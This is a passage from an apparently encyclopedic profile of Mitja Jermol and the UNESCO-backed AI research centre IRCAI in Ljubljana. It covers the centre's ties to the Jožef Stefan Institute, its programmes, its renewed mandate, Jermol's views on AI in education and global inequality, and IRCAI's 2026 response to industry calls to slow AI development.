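In March 2020 Jermol expected the centre to spend about two years hosted by the Jožef Stefan Institute and then operate independently. The Slovenia Times reported that it would soon become a legal person. The ministry had also proposed to UNESCO that the centre be part of the institute only "in the initial phase".

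The centre has apparently not separated from the institute. In May 2026, four years after it was due to leave, the institute's director, Leon Cizelj, was proud to have it as an important part of the institute's research environment (IRCAI, 2026). Staff on IRCAI's current team page have the institute's e-mail addresses. In November 2026, IRCAI (2026) still described "JSI/IRCAI" as a single partner in PERISCOPE, a project that produces teaching materials on disinformation, whereas a fully separate centre would normally join under its own name.

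The 2021 launch slides call the centre "independent", but they also state that the institute hosts it and the government funds it. The agreement clearly makes the centre independent of UNESCO, but it does not provide for independence from the institute. Its title places the centre "at the Jožef Stefan Institute", and the state's money reaches the centre through the institute. Moving the centre out of the institute might therefore have required revising the agreement, which would have needed UNESCO's written consent.

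The centre also had less reason to leave than Jermol's timetable implied. Its entry in the COBISS research register, *Mednarodni raziskovalni center za umetno inteligenco*, listed only five researchers in August 2026, including Jermol and Shawe-Taylor. A group that small would gain little from running its own accounts, buildings and personnel office. Staying also kept it close to the AI department, which has about 40 researchers, and to CT3, which Jermol continued to lead alongside his work at IRCAI.

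## Deputy director of IRCAI: his work and stated views on AI, 2021–2026

Jermol had a different title in IRCAI's early years. The undated biography accompanying his lecture *Opening Education with Artificial Intelligence* lists him as the centre's chief project officer, responsible for projects that apply AI to the Sustainable Development Goals. By October 2025 IRCAI was calling him deputy director. On 25 November 2026 its team page listed him as "deputy head" under John Shawe-Taylor.

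He still held the UNESCO Chair in open education in September 2026, according to Frankfurter Buchmesse. He probably still heads CT3 too, though that is less certain. The lecture biography lists that post and the newer Frankfurt one does not, but short biographies often drop older jobs. Slovenia also once planned to turn CT3 into IRCAI, and the two still overlap (one of IRCAI's multimedia producers has a VideoLectures.NET e-mail address), so whoever wrote the Frankfurt biography may have seen little point in naming both.

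### What IRCAI does

IRCAI marked its sixth anniversary in May 2026 with a two-day event, where it presented its work as six "strategic pillars". IRCAI did not spell out which programmes belong to which pillar, but most are fairly easy to place:

- AI Academy: the International AI Olympiad, which IRCAI helped to organise for 90 young people in September 2024 and hosted in Ljubljana, with 102, in February 2026.
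- Science and Development: research such as RAIDO, an EU project on trustworthy and "green" AI, which presented its results in London in November 2026.
- International Engagement and Policy Work: UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, and a summer school on digital policy for decision-makers in the Caribbean.
- AI Entrepreneurship and Impact: a fellowship for climate startups, run with Amazon.
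- Infrastructure and Digital Platforms: the AI Tools Radar, a 2025 service for public bodies, the media and the courts.
- Outreach: the Top 100, a list of AI projects from around the world.

Some of this was already in the plans IRCAI presented at its 2021 launch. The Olympiad and the academic journal, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development*, now exist. The help desk for governments and the "social impact bonds" do not appear among IRCAI's news items, so they may not have gone ahead.

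IRCAI singles out a few of the Top 100 projects as "outstanding". One, Mbaza AI, is an open-source algorithm for monitoring wildlife in places without reliable internet. Another, in the Mexican state of Jalisco, is a referral system that checks images of patients' eyes for damage from diabetes because the state has too few specialists to do it. Other organisations built these projects, so the list mainly provides publicity. Some entries must have needed little publicity, such as NASA Harvest, which was among the first ten outstanding projects, and a later choice from the International Finance Corporation. IRCAI describes what the projects do, but not what they gained from being listed.

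IRCAI started its climate fellowship in 2023 with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The fellowship pays for startups to build a proof of concept, a first working version that shows whether an idea is feasible. IRCAI and AWS announced eight startups in November 2024 and 23 in July 2025. The fourth round opened in September 2026 and, according to IRCAI, will take up to ten startups, with extreme heat as a special area of interest. It offers up to $2 million in AWS credits. Credits pay for computing on Amazon's own machines, so they presumably cost Amazon less than the same sum in cash and may also win it customers. They are still useful to a startup whose main expense is computing.

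When IRCAI announced RAIDO, it said it had secured 9 million in EU funding. EU grants of that size usually go to a whole consortium, so the centre's own share was probably much smaller.

It is hard to tell how much Jermol contributed to these projects. As chief project officer he was responsible for projects of this kind, but IRCAI's news summaries of the Top 100, the Olympiad and the fellowship don't mention him. The team page lists 23 people, including one on leave, and five of the others have project management in their job titles. The programme most clearly linked to him is still OE4BW, which he helped to design before IRCAI existed.

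### The renewed mandate

The first agreement with UNESCO was for six years from October 2020. At the anniversary event, Leon Cizelj, the institute's director, said that UNESCO had extended the centre's status for another eight years. If the new term starts when the old one ends, it will last until October 2034.

Jermol presented the centre's achievements at the same event. According to IRCAI's summary of his remarks, the renewed mandate brings the centre into a "mature phase" in which it should have "strategic, global, and measurable impact" on education, sustainable development and responsible digital transformation.

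The word "measurable" matters here because IRCAI has mostly published counts of activity, such as startups chosen, projects listed and young people at an Olympiad. To measure impact, it would also have to find out, for instance, how many of the 23 startups from 2025 went on to cut emissions, or what became of the Top 100 projects a few years later. The summary gives no targets and no method for setting them.

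An outside evaluation could fill part of this gap. The 2020 agreement required UNESCO to evaluate the centre before any renewal, so one should exist, but no published version has been found. The renewal suggests that UNESCO was satisfied. The other praise from May 2026 came from speakers at an anniversary party, among them Slovenia's foreign minister, Tanja Fajon, whose government founded the centre.

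### AI in the classroom

Most of what Jermol has said publicly about AI since 2021 concerns education. That year he gave a one-hour online talk at North-West University in South Africa, advertised as *Opening up Education with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). His lecture for eMadrid, a network of Madrid universities that studies educational technology, had almost the same title, and its abstract sets out his argument.

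Jermol wrote that AI was already used in factories, shops, cybersecurity and the military, but that few AI systems were widely used in education. He wanted a "responsive" environment that would follow each learner or teacher and draw on knowledge, courses and services from around the world. The tools he planned to show, all from the Jožef Stefan Institute, suggest roughly how this would work. Software works out what a text or video is about, whatever its language, and builds a model of the user. It then constructs a learning path, an order in which to study the material. Afterwards it assesses what the user can do, and the user may earn a micro-credential, a certificate for a short piece of learning. X5gon, the recommendation system for open materials, covered the first half of this process.

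The abstract is optimistic. Jermol did not mention privacy, although a system that follows every learner has to collect a lot of data about them, and many of them would be children. He also listed "a global learning general AI" among the institute's existing solutions without explaining what it was.

By February 2025 his emphasis had moved from what AI could do to how schools should test whether it works. He had just attended the NextGen AI Summit in Milan, where the Italian education ministry brought together more than 1,500 students, teachers, school leaders and experts. Alessandra Ricciardi then interviewed him for the newspaper *Italia Oggi*, and IRCAI published the English text. Jermol told her that AI was a chance to rethink how teachers teach, but was developing so fast that it needed constant "testing and validation in real teaching and learning contexts". He said schools should then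 share what they learn.

This is his most practical proposal, and a sensible one, because a tool that does well in a demonstration may do badly in a room of thirty pupils, some of whom will use it to avoid the work. But he did not say who should run the tests, what they should measure or what should happen to a tool that fails. Such testing is also easy to neglect. The available accounts of X5gon and OE4BW, both close to Jermol's own work, contain little evidence of how much learners gained from either.

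His second proposal was to give students "opportunities and tools" to shape teaching programmes, methods and policy. He said the students in Milan knew that nobody had an established way of using AI well in school and were eager to help find one. He also thought that other countries should try the Italian initiative, with UNESCO Chairs like his own helping to spread it. An event like this can show that students care, although those who attend are probably keener than most. The proposal's weak point is that a summit does not oblige a ministry to act on students' ideas, and Jermol suggested no arrangement that would, such as seats on a curriculum committee.

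He said that young people should question everything and take part in the debate about AI, and that the scientific method matters more "in a world where everything can be manipulated". Few people would disagree, but critical thinking is difficult to teach, and he did not say what schools should add to their timetables or drop from them.

In October 2025 IRCAI opened its report on ASEFClassNet18, a teachers' conference in Slovenia, with a quotation from Jermol, "AI will not transform education, people will." In the interview he had said that AI could change learning systems, which seems to give AI a larger role. The two statements are compatible if he means that AI makes changes possible and that teachers and governments choose among them. Wayne Holmes, who holds the institute's newer UNESCO Chair, and Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University made a similar point at the anniversary event,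 stressing that AI should support learners and teachers and not replace human thinking or relationships. Their version is more useful because it rules out some uses of AI, such as a ministry buying AI tutors and dismissing its teachers. Jermol's statement does not exclude this, since people would still be the ones transforming education.

### Inequality between countries

Ricciardi also asked whether AI in schools could reduce inequality, including for less advanced countries. Jermol answered, "Absolutely." He cited UNESCO's position that education is a human right which helps lift people out of poverty, and said AI and open educational resources together had "enormous potential" to make that right a reality.

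He didn't explain how, but his other work suggests the reasoning. An open licence lets a teacher translate a textbook, but translating takes time and skill that a poor school may lack. AI can now do much of that work cheaply, which makes the licence more useful.

Jermol then partly undercut this by warning that the richest countries do most AI development, which could widen the gap between them and the rest. He listed organisations discussing the problem, from the UN to the African Union, and concluded that "concrete and timely action is needed", but he did not specify any.

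Open resources only partly solve the problem he described, because they lower the price of teaching materials but do not affect who builds the AI. A school could have free textbooks in its own language and still depend on a foreign company for the model that translated them. That company would control the model's price and how well it handles the language. To reduce this dependence, a country would need computing power and trained people, or at least models it can run and modify itself.

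IRCAI has come closer to such measures than Jermol has. In April 2026 it took part in a UNESCO consultation in Paris to prepare for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. According to IRCAI (2026), participants called for action on shortages of computing power, talent and infrastructure, and saw value in open models with suitable safeguards. IRCAI said it could help develop AI talent and involve more of the Global South. It did not mention Jermol in this account, and most of the ideas came from the meeting as a whole.

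### IRCAI's reply to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models gain new capabilities. He argued that models could now improve themselves and might advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him the same day, according to Mladina's *»Upočasniti moramo tempo«* (2026).

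On 21 September, IRCAI published a reply that referred only to "leading technology executives" but was probably aimed at Amodei's call. IRCAI argued that the world needs "not less science, but substantially more research" into how to develop AI safely, ethically and in the public interest, and proposed an international research agenda for AI that is "ethical by design". IRCAI's summary of the reply names no speaker, so this is the centre's position, and there is no evidence that Jermol wrote the reply or spoke for it.

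Tribe (2026) reported in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* that the executives also wanted international cooperation and safety standards. They had not really asked for less science. In July, Amodei and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. That is largely a request for research, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One reason to want a slowdown is to give safety research time to catch up, so a person could easily support both a slowdown and more research. The disagreement is over whether companies should keep making their models more capable in the meantime, which IRCAI's summary leaves open.

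IRCAI's position does have a practical advantage, because research can start without a treaty. A slowdown only works if rivals join in, and the US government had already refused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But if Amodei is right about how fast AI is developing, safety research could grow substantially and still fall further behind.

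"Ethical by design" means building ethical requirements into a system from the start instead of correcting it after release. For example, a company making essay-grading software would check during development that it did not mark down pupils for writing in a second language. Tawfik Jelassi, a UNESCO official, had already argued for this approach at a February 2026 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026), saying that people trust ethical systems more and are more willing to adopt them.

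The usual objection to ethics by design is that nobody has to comply. In *From Ethics to Effective Legal Protection*, Moraes (2026) compared it with "legal protection by design", which builds legally binding safeguards into the technology. Moraes found that ethics by design is not enforceable and has no way to settle conflicts between principles. The maker of the essay grader could decide that the check was too expensive and skip it, unless a law such as the EU's AI Act required it. Moraes concluded that ethics by design can complement binding law but should not replace it. IRCAI's research agenda could include work on enforcement, but the centre's short statement of its case mentions only research, not regulation.

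### Frankfurt, and subjects he has not addressed

On 17 September, four days before that reply to Amodei's call, Jermol was on the programme of an online event about trust in AI, presented by IRCAI and hosted by the journalist Felix Zeltner. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Truth or Fake?* (2026) describes it as an interactive discussion of misinformation, creativity and cultural diversity in publishing, with live music and audience questions. The subject suited Jermol, who had worked in educational publishing before joining the institute, but no account of what he said there has turned up.

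IRCAI then held an event called "AI in Culture – Truth or Fiction?" at the book fair itself on 7 October. IRCAI (2026) had announced in August that the event would cover how AI is changing the way people create, share and find knowledge. It did not name any speakers, so it is uncertain whether Jermol took part.

Jermol has made no known public statements about loss of control, the possibility that people will be unable to correct or stop an advanced AI system, or about alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the goals its developers intend. He is also not known to have said publicly whether governments should regulate AI with binding rules. In 2020 he listed policy and regulation among the new centre's activities, but he did not say which rules he favoured. His warning in 2025 that people should avoid becoming "victims of AI" was about critical thinking in schools.

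His colleague Marko Grobelnik has gone further into these subjects. At a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI at UNESCO's headquarters, Grobelnik spoke about the strategic risks of generative AI and the need to monitor it in real time, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*. The conference stressed the need for international "red lines", or limits that AI developers must not cross. Jermol may agree with all of this. The interviewer in 2025 asked him about schools, and his lectures were on the same subject, so he may never have been asked about these risks in public.
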